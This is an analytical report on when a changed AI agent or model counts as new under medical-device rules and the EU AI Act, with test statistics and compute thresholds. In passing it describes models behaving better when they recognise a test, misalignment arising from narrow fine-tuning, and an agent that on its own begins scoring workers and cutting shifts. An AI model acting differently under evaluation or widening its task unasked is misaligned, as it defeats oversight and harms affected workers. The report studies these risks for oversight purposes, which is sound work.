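Whether a change needs a new UDI-DI therefore depends on its effect, but the regulation also lists changes that typically have such an effect, including new or modified algorithms, new user interfaces and new connections to other systems. If the same rules applied to the purchasing agent, changes B, C and D would probably each need a new UDI-DI, and so would change A if it altered performance.

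The EU keeps database entries for medical devices that are no longer on sale, so a manufacturer cannot erase a device's bad history by withdrawing it. For devices that a manufacturer can assemble in several ways, such as CT scanners, one device identifier (UDI-DI) covers a whole group of configurations described in advance. A wholesaler that switches its agent between two AI models according to price could likewise declare and test both under one identifier.

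The EU's deadlines would be too slow for agents. A manufacturer has 30 days to update its database entry after a change that needs no new UDI-DI. The supplier would receive about 16 orders in that time.

### The flowchart in MDCG 2020-3

MDCG's *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (2023), known as MDCG 2020-3, deals with a similar decision. Manufacturers can keep selling devices approved under older EU law until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of device, provided they make no significant change to the design or intended purpose. The guidance is not binding. Its flowchart for software asks five questions:

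- Does the software have a new operating system or component, or a major change to one?
- Has the manufacturer changed the architecture, the database structure or an algorithm?
- Does an algorithm now act where the software used to require a user's input?
- Is there a new user interface, medical feature, connection to other systems or way of presenting data?
- Does the change worsen the balance of benefit and risk?

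A single "yes" in the flowchart makes the change significant. The question about user input applies to the purchasing agent. If the wholesaler deleted the system prompt sentence telling the agent to ask a manager about large orders, the hash would change just as it would for a corrected typo, but the flowchart would class the deletion as significant because it removes a person from the decision. MDCG also treats extending a device's purpose as significant and narrowing it as not significant. By that standard, adding the payment tool would matter more than removing it.

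Even this list requires judgment about effects. One question in the flowchart is whether an algorithm has changed at all, but MDCG's examples of non-significant changes include an algorithm change that does not affect diagnosis or treatment. MDCG also lets a manufacturer replace an electronic component with another of the same specification. That rule would not help with change C, because nobody can specify a language model precisely enough that any model meeting the specification could replace it.

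The manufacturer makes the initial judgment and keeps the evidence for it. When in doubt, it should ask its notified body, the independent organization that certifies its devices. The wholesaler would also be judging its own changes, so the supplier has reason to want an outside check.

A change can need a new identifier without needing a new approval. MDCG 2020-3 treats a new interface language as non-significant, but MDCG's guidance on identifiers requires a new UDI-DI for it.

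### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to a medical device. A 2022 law lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan for an AI device describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their impact.

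The FDA's December 2024 version of the guidance advises manufacturers to include only a few specific changes, keep them within the device's intended use and set the pass marks beforehand. The manufacturer should test each new version against both the original device and the version it would replace. Testing only against the version it would replace could miss a slow decline. If each update added 0.2 percentage points to the failure rate, no single increase would look serious, but after ten updates the rate would be 2 points higher.

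If a version fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it should record the result and not release that version. A version that passes still needs a new UDI, so users can see that the device has changed even though the FDA has not reviewed it again.

Other countries may adopt similar plans. In August, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the forum also limits planned changes to the original intended use and stresses version control, so that everyone knows which version a regulator authorized.

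The wholesaler could agree on such a plan with the supplier. It might cover weekly tool updates and successive versions of the same model, each with its own test. Change D would fall outside the plan because payments extend what the agent is for. (The EU AI Act also makes an exception for some changes that a provider planned in advance.)

A planned change to one system can still cause problems for others who rely on its output. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first system's vendor releases a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The alarms may then work less well, even though nobody has changed the alarm system. The wholesaler should therefore notify the supplier of every new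 version, even one the supplier agreed to in advance.

Device regulators have little experience with anything like the purchasing agent. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that the FDA's earlier work mostly concerned predictive or adaptive systems, and that a generative AI device may also change when its underlying model does, as in change A. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026) adds that manufacturers may have to monitor that underlying model as well as their own. The FDA (2026) was still asking for public comments on such devices in August, and MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

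### A procedure for sorting changes

The wholesaler could adapt these rules into four steps:

1. Compare the new manifest with the old one. If every line is the same, and the wholesaler knows of no update behind an unchanged name, make no new entry.
2. Issue a new identifier if a different operator has taken over the agent, the agent has gained a new power, a person no longer approves something they used to approve, or the wholesaler has switched to a model that is neither a successor to the old one nor declared in advance.
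3. Make a new version if the change is on an agreed list of minor ones, such as a security patch to the scaffold or a file conversion that leaves the weights identical.
4. Test any other change against both the first version under the identifier and the latest one. If the agent passes, make a new version. If it fails, keep the old version running or release the new one under a new identifier.

| Change | Result | Reason |
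|---|---|---|
| A: updated model, same name | New version if it passes | The wholesaler has to learn of the update first, from a notice or its own monitoring |
| B: fine-tuning | New version if it passes | The tests should go beyond ordering, because narrow training can alter unrelated behavior |
| C: cheaper model | New identifier, unless the wholesaler declared and tested the model in advance | The supplier's record describes a different model |
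| D: new prompt and payment tool | New identifier | The agent can now move money |

After change D, the supplier could still treat the 200 old orders as evidence of how well the agent orders stock, but not of how it pays invoices.

### How many trials a behavioral test needs

Suppose the two companies agree that a changed agent may keep its identifier if it fails in fewer than 1 percent of orders. An agent with failure rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure. For 95 percent confidence, an agent that fails exactly 1 percent of the time should have at most a 5 percent chance of passing:

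0.99<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The wholesaler therefore needs 299 clean trials, or 473 if the test allows one failure and 628 if it allows two. To show that failures stay below 0.1 percent, the wholesaler would need 2,995 clean trials.

The supplier receives only 200 orders a year, so most trials would have to be simulated. Kapoor and colleagues paid roughly $1.84 per run for their benchmarks. At that rate, 299 trials would cost about $550, and testing after every weekly update would cost about $29,000 a year. That expense is a good reason to keep an agreed list of minor changes that need no test.

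The test also often fails good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.45 percent would complete 299 trials without a failure only 26 percent of the time. A longer test that allows a few failures would pass such an agent more often.

A pass also does not show that the agent is unchanged, because its failure rate could have risen from 0.1 to 0.9 percent. Comparing two versions takes many more trials. As calculated earlier, telling a 1 percent failure rate from a 2 percent rate takes about 2,300 runs of each version.

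An operator could cheat by repeating the test until the agent passes. An agent that fails 1 percent of the time has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. The FDA's nonbinding guidance addresses this by advising manufacturers to record failures they cannot resolve and to repeat a test only if the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan.

### Trials that miss the change

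The 299 trials support a conclusion only about orders like those tested. Suppose 5 percent of the purchasing agent's real orders involve a disputed delivery, and an update makes it mishandle 40 percent of those. Its overall failure rate is now at least 2 percent, so a random sample of 299 orders would almost certainly include a failure. But if the wholesaler tested only routine orders, the agent could pass every trial. The wholesaler could make this mistake honestly, because it will naturally test what it expects the update to affect.

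The FDA recommends that test data be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. Similarly, the supplier or an auditor could draw trials at random from the supplier's past orders and keep the selection secret until the test. But past orders can't test a new capability such as the payment tool, so someone would have to write new trials for it.

A model may also behave better in a trial because it recognizes that it is being tested. If it recognizes a share *r* of the trials and never fails in those, its failure rate in the test is only (1 − *r*)*p*. After 299 clean trials, the supplier can conclude only that

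*p* < 1% / (1 − *r*).

If *r* were 43 percent, the rate at which Mythos 5.2 acted on such a suspicion in Anthropic's audits, the limit would rise from 1 to about 1.75 percent, and the wholesaler would need 525 clean trials to bring it back to 1 percent. If *r* were 90 percent, the limit would be 10 percent. A model that recognized every trial could pass with any failure rate. Nobody knows *r* precisely, so the wholesaler cannot simply add trials to make up for it. Replaying real past orders should help, because they are harder to tell from live ones.

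### Too many identifiers or too few

If the wholesaler issues new identifiers too readily, it discards a useful record, and the supplier would again need 80 clean orders to break even on a $10,000 sale.

An operator with a bad record benefits from the same reset, as with any easily replaced pseudonym. If an agent had failed in 20 of its 200 orders, the supplier would estimate its failure rate at 21/220, or 9.5 percent. A new identifier would lower that to 5 percent, the estimate for any new agent. Operators with good records have reason to avoid a reset, so the supplier should be suspicious of an unexplained one.

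The supplier could use the link to the old record to start each successor at 5 percent or at its predecessor's estimated rate, whichever is higher. The agent with 20 failures would then gain nothing from a new identifier. This is harsh on an operator that has fixed a bad agent, so the supplier might accept an independent test as a reason to start at 5 percent.

If the wholesaler issues new identifiers too rarely, the supplier may trust an agent that has not earned it. Suppose the wholesaler makes change C without telling the supplier, and the cheaper model fails in 5 percent of orders. The supplier still expects a failure rate of 0.45 percent, so it accepts $10,000 orders for a $100 profit. After one failure, its estimate is still below 1 percent, so it continues. A second failure usually pushes the estimate above 1 percent, but that failure comes after 40 orders on average, and by then the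 supplier has lost $20,000.

The wholesaler can profit by wrongly keeping a good record after a major change or wrongly dropping a bad one after a minor change. The two companies should therefore agree on the rules before either knows which outcome it would prefer.

Operators also don't need one rule that suits every counterparty. If the wholesaler publishes each version with separate hashes for its components, a seller of printer paper can ignore most of the changes. A hospital dealing with an outside agent could treat every new model as a new agent, even if the operator keeps the same identifier, because a bad update might otherwise go unnoticed until patient records had leaked.

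## When a modified high-risk system gets a new provider under the EU AI Act

The wholesaler and the supplier can agree when a changed agent counts as a new one, but for AI systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, the Act sets the rule. A large enough change requires a new legal assessment and can also make another company responsible for the system. The responsible company, called the provider, is the one that develops a system or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name.

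A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product that already needs an outside safety check, or a safety component of one, such as AI software for robot-assisted surgery. Or its intended use can be listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an employment example. Ordering stock is not on the list, so none of changes A to D would make the purchasing agent high-risk.

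Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment against the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, notes that biometric systems are the only Annex III use that currently involves outside assessors. A company that sells hiring software therefore assesses its own product.

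### Substantial modification

Schnurr imagines a retailer that buys a tool to screen job applications. The vendor has assessed the tool only for ranking applicants for entry-level retail jobs against a defined set of skills. Under the Act, the vendor is the provider and the retailer is the deployer, meaning a business that uses a system under its own authority.

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

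The first trigger depends on what "affects" means. If a retrained version of the hiring tool is more accurate overall but slightly less accurate for applicants over 50, the vendor could argue that it still meets every requirement, so its compliance is unaffected. A regulator could reply that the old test results no longer describe the tool, so nobody has shown that it complies. Schnurr suggests an intermediate reading, in which compliance is probably affected if the tool's performance, or a property such as bias or robustness, changes significantly.

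A substantially modified system counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider set them out at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. For example, the vendor might document that the tool will adjust its rankings as recruiters accept or reject its suggestions, and that selection rates for men and women will stay within a stated distance of each other. Learning within that limit needs no new assessment, but exceeding it might require one. Systems that don't learn in use can be treated similarly, because the definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23) excludes changes that the provider planned in the first assessment.

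The vendor can therefore influence who has to deal with later changes. Assessing the tool for every kind of job and a wide range of settings takes more work before release, but it lets customers adapt the tool freely. A narrow assessment saves the vendor money, but customers are then more likely to make a substantial modification without realizing it.

### Three ways to become the provider

The current text, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, sets out three ways a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party can become the provider of a high-risk system.

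In the simplest case, the retailer puts its own name or trademark on the hiring tool and becomes the provider, even if it changes nothing else. A contract between the two companies can still allocate the duties differently.

A company also becomes the provider if it makes a substantial modification and the system remains high-risk. If the vendor makes the modification itself, it stays the provider but has to carry out the new assessment.

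Finally, a company can give a high-risk purpose to a system that did not have one. In another of Schnurr's examples, a firm licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the chat system a job description and CVs, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system, although the chat system is technically unchanged.

The outcome is less clear if a company gives all its employees a chat assistant and the personnel department starts using it to summarize CVs or compare candidates' qualifications. People still rank the candidates, but the assistant shapes what they see. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users of AI into providers of high-risk systems. The Act lets a provider classify a system as not high-risk if it only does preparatory work for a listed use and poses no significant risk. This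 might cover summaries, but comparing candidates is closer to the decision itself. A national authority that disagrees with the classification can require corrections.

### What the first provider still owes

Once another company becomes the provider, the vendor is no longer the provider of "that specific AI system". It presumably remains the provider of the unmodified copies its other customers use.

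Article 25(2) also requires the vendor to help the new provider. The retailer may have no AI engineers and no record of how the vendor trained or tested the tool, so it could hardly complete a conformity assessment alone. In June, Schnurr complained that the Act did not specify how much help the first provider had to give. The July amendment partly fills this gap. Where relevant, the first provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give targeted technical access, including for testing. The amendment also allows fines for breaching these duties. It does not settle how much the vendor may withhold, because Article 25 still protects trade secrets.

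A first provider does not have to give this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. The hiring tool's vendor could not easily rely on this exception, since its tool is already high-risk. The developer of the general-purpose chat system could, but it may still have to help under Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the companies that supply its models, tools and other components. The agreement must cover the information and access the provider needs. Article 25(4) has no similar opt-out. It exempts free and open-source tools, but not free and open-source general-purpose AI models.

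Such agreements may be hard to arrange. *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a summary from CERRE, the Brussels think tank that published Schnurr's paper, warns that a provider may be unable to identify every upstream supplier, let alone sign a contract with each. It proposes that each company instead pass information to its direct customer through their existing contract.

The vendor may also not know that it is no longer the provider. Schnurr finds no direct duty in the Act for a company to tell the original provider that it has modified the system. The new provider must register the system in an EU database, but a retailer that doesn't realize it has become a provider won't do so.

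### The Blue Guide and two neighboring laws

The AI Act's test comes from EU product safety law. The Commission's Blue Guide, a 2022 notice on applying EU product rules, sets three criteria for treating a modified product as new:

1. The product's original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee.
2. The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
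3. Someone makes the product available or puts it into service.

Suppose a workshop fits a saw with a faster motor than its maker assessed. The new motor changes the saw's performance and makes it more dangerous, so if the workshop then sells the saw, it meets all three criteria.

The AI Act's wording is broader in one respect, because it does not separately require a new hazard or a higher risk. Under a literal reading, a modification that changes the system's purpose is substantial even if it makes the system no more dangerous. A court might still consider the Blue Guide's second criterion, since the AI Act's definition draws on the same body of law.

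Under the Blue Guide, a manufacturer also need not repeat tests on aspects the modification did not affect, and a software update can count as maintenance if it does not affect compliance. If the vendor changed only how the hiring tool reads CVs, it could probably reuse its earlier evidence on matters such as data storage. The Blue Guide is not binding, but the EU's Machinery Regulation will put a similar definition into law from January 2027.

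The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for products with digital elements, uses nearly the same two triggers as the AI Act. According to Schnurr, the test in the Commission's draft guidance is whether an update introduces risks that the original assessment did not anticipate, such as a new route for attackers or a higher chance of a known attack. Because the Cyber Resilience Act is about security, the same update can have different results under the two laws. If the vendor let applicants upload videos, attackers might gain a way in, which would matter under both. Retraining that made the tool less accurate for older applicants would matter under the AI Act but probably not under the Cyber Resilience Act.

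The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for harm from defective products, including software, that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. Where product safety law already defines a substantial modification, the directive uses that definition; otherwise its test resembles the Blue Guide's. Unlike the high-risk rules, the directive applies whatever a system is used for. But only people can claim under it, so the purchasing agent's supplier, a company, would have to rely on its contract with the wholesaler.

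### Four changes to a hiring tool

In Schnurr's first case, which is fairly clear, the retailer begins using the tool to assess employees for promotion. It feeds the tool performance reviews and attendance data, which the vendor did not use for training or validation, and adds a feature that judges applicants from video recordings. Unless the vendor foresaw all these changes in the initial conformity assessment, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification and become the provider. Schnurr leaves open four variants that are harder to decide.

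In the first case, the retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies instead of just entry-level jobs. The software is the same, so only the purpose could have changed. Schnurr argues that moving from one listed use to another, such as from recruitment to promotion, is presumably a substantial change, but that expansion within a single use is ambiguous. Here the vendor assessed the tool for entry-level retail jobs, and finance director isn't one, which is a good argument for treating the change as substantial. If the vendor had described the purpose as "ranking job applicants", using the tool for all vacancies would probably not have changed that purpose.

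In the second, the personnel department regularly retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications. The kind of data stays the same, but accuracy may shift between demographic groups. If the vendor planned for retraining and set limits on such shifts, a version within those limits should need no new assessment. If the vendor never considered retraining, each new version might affect compliance, and the retailer would need to test for bias after each round to find out.

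Several minor updates could also add up to a substantial modification. Schnurr suggests that regulators could require periodic checks for this, although the checks would add to providers' costs. Comparing the updated system with the original version would serve the same purpose as the FDA's advice to test each medical-device update against the first approved version.

In the third variant, the retailer lowers the cut-off for the shortlist and changes the scoring weights, which set how much each criterion counts towards an applicant's rank. These weights are settings, not the weights inside the model. The vendor provides the screen for adjusting them and the cut-off, so it evidently expected some changes. That helps the retailer only if the first assessment covered the settings it chose. If the vendor tested experience at between 20 and 40 percent of the score, a retailer that raised it to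 90 percent could not claim that the result was foreseen in the assessment. A careful vendor would prevent customers from choosing settings outside the range it had tested.

In the fourth case, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version, and accuracy changes significantly. This resembles change A or C, depending on how different the new model is. The swap is probably a substantial modification if the first assessment did not cover it. But the vendor remains the provider, so the retailer does not take on the provider's duties just by receiving the update.

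It is less clear who the provider is if the model's developer updates the model under the same name and the vendor does nothing. Article 25(1) applies to any third party that makes a substantial modification, so on a literal reading the developer could become the provider of a hiring tool it doesn't know exists. It seems more sensible to hold the vendor responsible, because it chose a model name that could later refer to a different model, and it can test the finished tool. The wording does not guarantee that result, but a vendor can avoid the problem by using a fixed model version.

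A vendor may also try out a new model on some users before releasing it to everyone. The Act exempts testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Real-world testing of high-risk systems has its own rules, including a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. A vendor might send one retailer in ten to the new version of a tool already on sale, so two retailers could use different versions under the same product name on the same day. Schnurr thinks such a trial could count either as research or as deployment of a modified system.

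Schnurr wants the Commission to publish criteria and examples of changes that do and do not qualify, as regulators have for medical devices. He also wants the definition to generally exclude routine updates, so that companies are not afraid to improve their systems. CERRE discloses that its series received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though they bear no responsibility for the paper. Companies that often update AI products would benefit from a narrow definition, so his advice on the threshold deserves more caution than his account of the law.

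### An agent that drifts into a high-risk use

All three routes in Article 25(1) assume that a company has done something to the system. Schnurr describes an agent that enters a high-risk area without anyone deciding it should. Its provider adds planning and outside tools to a general-purpose system, a customer connects it to software across the whole organization, and the agent starts doing high-risk work as part of a broader task.

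Suppose the wholesaler buys an agent of this kind and tells it to reduce late deliveries. The agent finds that some orders leave the warehouse slowly, starts scoring workers by packing speed, and recommends fewer shifts for the slowest ones. Managing workers is on the Commission's list of high-risk areas, but the wholesaler asked only for fewer late deliveries and the vendor sold a general assistant.

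Article 25(1)(c) makes a company the provider if it modifies a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The wholesaler and the vendor can each say that they never chose to assess workers, and the vendor may not be able to see what its customers' agents do. If both are right, nobody has modified the purpose, and the workers may lose the protection of the high-risk rules.

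There are reasons to hold either company responsible. The vendor gave the agent its ability to plan and act, and can add restrictions for every customer at once. The wholesaler gave it access to staff records and can more easily notice that it has begun to recommend shifts. If the wholesaler had built the agent for its own use, it would already be the provider, and the only question would be whether the agent had become high-risk. Schnurr concludes that the article is poorly suited to purposes that emerge from a system's own behavior, and asks for guidance.

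The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, address part of the problem. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft covers agentic systems that coordinate linked actions if those actions serve a high-risk purpose. According to datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a provider that presents its system as broadly applicable without consistently excluding high-risk uses will be treated as intending those uses. Banning those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

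If this approach is kept after the consultation, the vendor of a "do anything" agent could be the provider of a high-risk system from the day it releases the agent. That would resolve some cases of drift without anyone having to identify who changed the purpose. It would not resolve cases where the vendor had genuinely excluded personnel decisions and the agent made them anyway.

### Dates and missing guidelines

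The rules on when a modified high-risk system gets a new provider do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them, along with most other high-risk duties, from August 2, 2026. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to Annex III uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which give companies an accepted way to show compliance. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the first harmonized standard, on quality management, had just appeared and the others were still in development.

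Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the new rules unless its design later changes significantly, in which case the full set of duties applies. The exemption covers a type and model of system, not just individual copies. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design in 2028 without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

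This gives vendors a reason to release products before the deadline and then leave them unchanged, which could discourage useful improvements. Few vendors of AI products could avoid changes for long, because model developers retire old versions. A vendor that relies on the exemption will need to show what its design was on the deadline and that the design has not changed significantly since. A dated, signed manifest would be good evidence of the original design.

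The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain, as listed in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Neither seems to have appeared by early December 2026, even in draft. On November 16, the Commission opened a consultation on a different part of the high-risk rules, announced in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The July amendment sets 2027 deadlines for some other guidance: August 1 for guidelines on how the Act fits with product safety law, and September 2 for guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after release. For general support on the high-risk rules, its only deadline is "in due time". Until the guidelines appear, a company that wants to adapt a high-risk system should ask the vendor which changes the vendor's assessment will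 cover, and put the answer in the contract.

### When the provider changes but the identifier doesn't

The AI Act, like an operator binding, attaches responsibility to a named company, but a change in the deployment can transfer that responsibility to another. The retailer operates the hiring tool throughout, so an identifier bound to the operator would stay the same when the retailer replaced the vendor as provider. The table shows what the other two bindings would reveal.

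| Change | Provider afterwards | Hash of the weights | Manifest of the deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer puts its own name on the tool | Retailer | Same | Same, unless it lists the brand |
| Retailer uses the tool for all jobs | Retailer, if the change is substantial | Same | Same, unless it lists the purpose |
| Retailer retrains the model | Retailer, if the change is substantial | New | New |
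| Retailer changes the scoring weights | Retailer, if the change is substantial | Same | New, if it covers these settings |
| Vendor installs a newer model | Vendor | New | New |
| A purchased agent drifts into managing staff | Unsettled | Same | Same |

No hash reliably shows when a system gets a new provider. Retraining within planned limits changes the hash but leaves the provider the same, and rebranding can create a new provider without changing the hash. The manifest is the best indicator, but it lists technical components, and the legal role depends partly on the system's purpose. The manifest also doesn't show which technical changes the provider planned for.

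An identifier for a high-risk agent should therefore come with a signed record that names the current provider and includes the purpose and the hash of the manifest that the provider assessed. A hospital could compare that hash with the one the agent presents now. If they differ, the hospital should ask who made the change and whether the assessment allowed for it, because the company named in the record may no longer be the provider. If they match, the hospital still has to check that its use falls within the stated purpose, because a use outside that purpose could make the hospital the provider.

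## When a modified general-purpose model gets a new provider under the EU AI Act

The purchasing agent is still not a high-risk system after the wholesaler fine-tunes its model on past orders (change B). But the EU AI Act also regulates the model inside an agent if it is a general-purpose AI model, which can do a wide range of tasks and which companies can build into many products. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

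A general-purpose model also has a provider, usually the company that developed it. The provider must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

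Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Fines may not come soon. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, prefers to talk to companies first and use its formal powers only if that fails, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

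The Act does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider, so the Commission set a criterion in its guidelines. These don't bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), dates the guidelines July 18, 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives both April 28 and July 18, 2026, but these dates are probably mistakes, since the official page mentions no revision and the 10²³ threshold that Mayer Brown quotes is already in the 2025 text.

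### Updates by the same developer

The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model. Pre-training is the long first stage of training that gives a model its general abilities. The model's lifecycle starts with that run and includes all later development by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release. If the provider fine-tunes or quantizes its own model, the result is legally the same model.

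Change A, the developer's update behind an unchanged name, therefore does not legally create a new model if the developer built the update from the same pre-training run, even though the hash of the weights changes. If the developer used a new pre-training run, the update is a new model, even under the old name. The supplier usually could not tell which had happened, since developers choose version numbers as they like.

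After an update, the developer must still keep documentation current throughout the model's lifecycle and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing the risks.

The lifecycle rule also affects deadlines. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 comply with the Act, and the Commission applies this deadline throughout each model's lifecycle. If a developer was already selling a model in early 2025 and releases an update from the same pre-training run in December 2026, it could therefore still have eight months to comply.

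### A third of the original training compute

A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification took more than a third of the compute (the number of operations) used to train the original model. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the final text applies this threshold only to downstream companies, not to the original provider.

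For many language models, the Commission accepts the approximation

*C* ≈ 6 · *P* · *D*,

where *C* is the training compute, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Suppose the developer of the wholesaler's 70-billion-parameter model trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took about

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

so the threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴. If the wholesaler fine-tunes the model on one billion tokens, it uses

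6 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations,

which is a five-thousandth of the threshold. The wholesaler does not become the model's provider.

A billion tokens is a lot of data for a wholesaler, equal to a million orders if each order's record takes up 1,000 tokens. To reach the threshold, the wholesaler would need five trillion tokens, a third of what the developer used. For ordinary fine-tuning, the rule amounts to comparing the number of tokens, because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations and cancels out. A token counts again each time the model trains on it, so a company could also reach the threshold by repeating a smaller data set many times.

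The Commission also accepts estimates based on hardware, which multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed used. At half their peak speed, eight of NVIDIA's H100 chips would complete the wholesaler's fine-tuning in about 30 hours, while 1,000 of them would take seven weeks to reach the threshold. Either kind of estimate may be off by up to 30 percent, which matters only to a company close to the threshold.

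If a modifier can't be expected to know how much compute the original training took, and can't estimate it, the modifier uses a fixed threshold instead.

| What the modifier knows | Threshold in operations |
|---|---|
| The original training compute, or enough to estimate it | A third of that compute; 2.1 × 10²⁴ in the example |
| Not the compute, and the model has no systemic risk | A third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² |
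| Not the compute, but the model has systemic risk | A third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

The fixed thresholds are usually stricter, because most models took more compute to train than the minimum for their class. If the wholesaler could not estimate its model's compute, it would reach the limit after about 79 billion tokens instead of five trillion. A company planning a large modification therefore has good reason to ask the developer how much compute the model took.

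An earlier draft would have made many more companies providers. It set a fixed limit of roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations for every model, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*. The wholesaler would have crossed that limit after training on about seven billion tokens, or 0.7 billion with a model ten times as large. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same data.

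Even above the threshold, the wholesaler might not become a provider if it rents the model and fine-tunes it through the developer's API. The developer may then count as the one making the modification, because it controls the weights, and the Commission says such control may be an important factor. If so, the lifecycle rule would apply, and no amount of fine-tuning would create a new provider.

To become the new provider, the company must also put the modified model on the EU market. Internal use counts as doing so if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights. A wholesaler whose agent only reorders stock could argue that its use meets neither condition, though a regulator might reply that reordering stock is essential for supplying its customers.

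### What the new provider owes

The European Commission requires a company that becomes a provider this way to document only its modification, and to cover only the data it used for the modification in its copyright policy and training summary. In the example, a company that trained the model on another six trillion tokens would have to account for those tokens, but not for the developer's 15 trillion. A company outside the EU also has to appoint a representative there.

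The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The modified model is then presumed to have it too, and the new provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the full duties to assess and reduce risks. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risks.

### Small training runs with large effects

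The European Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities, but gives practical reasons for using it. Compute combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in one number that companies can estimate fairly easily. A modification that takes a third of the original compute has probably also used a great deal of data, which the copyright policy and training summary cover. The high threshold also spares small firms a provider's obligations. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

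These are good reasons to think that a modification above the threshold is significant, but they don't show that one below it is insignificant. In the emergent misalignment experiments, fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. If each example were 1,000 tokens long, training the 70-billion-parameter model on that many examples would take about a millionth of the threshold compute. The threshold would have to be a million times lower to cover such a change, and it would then also cover nearly every harmless fine-tuning run.

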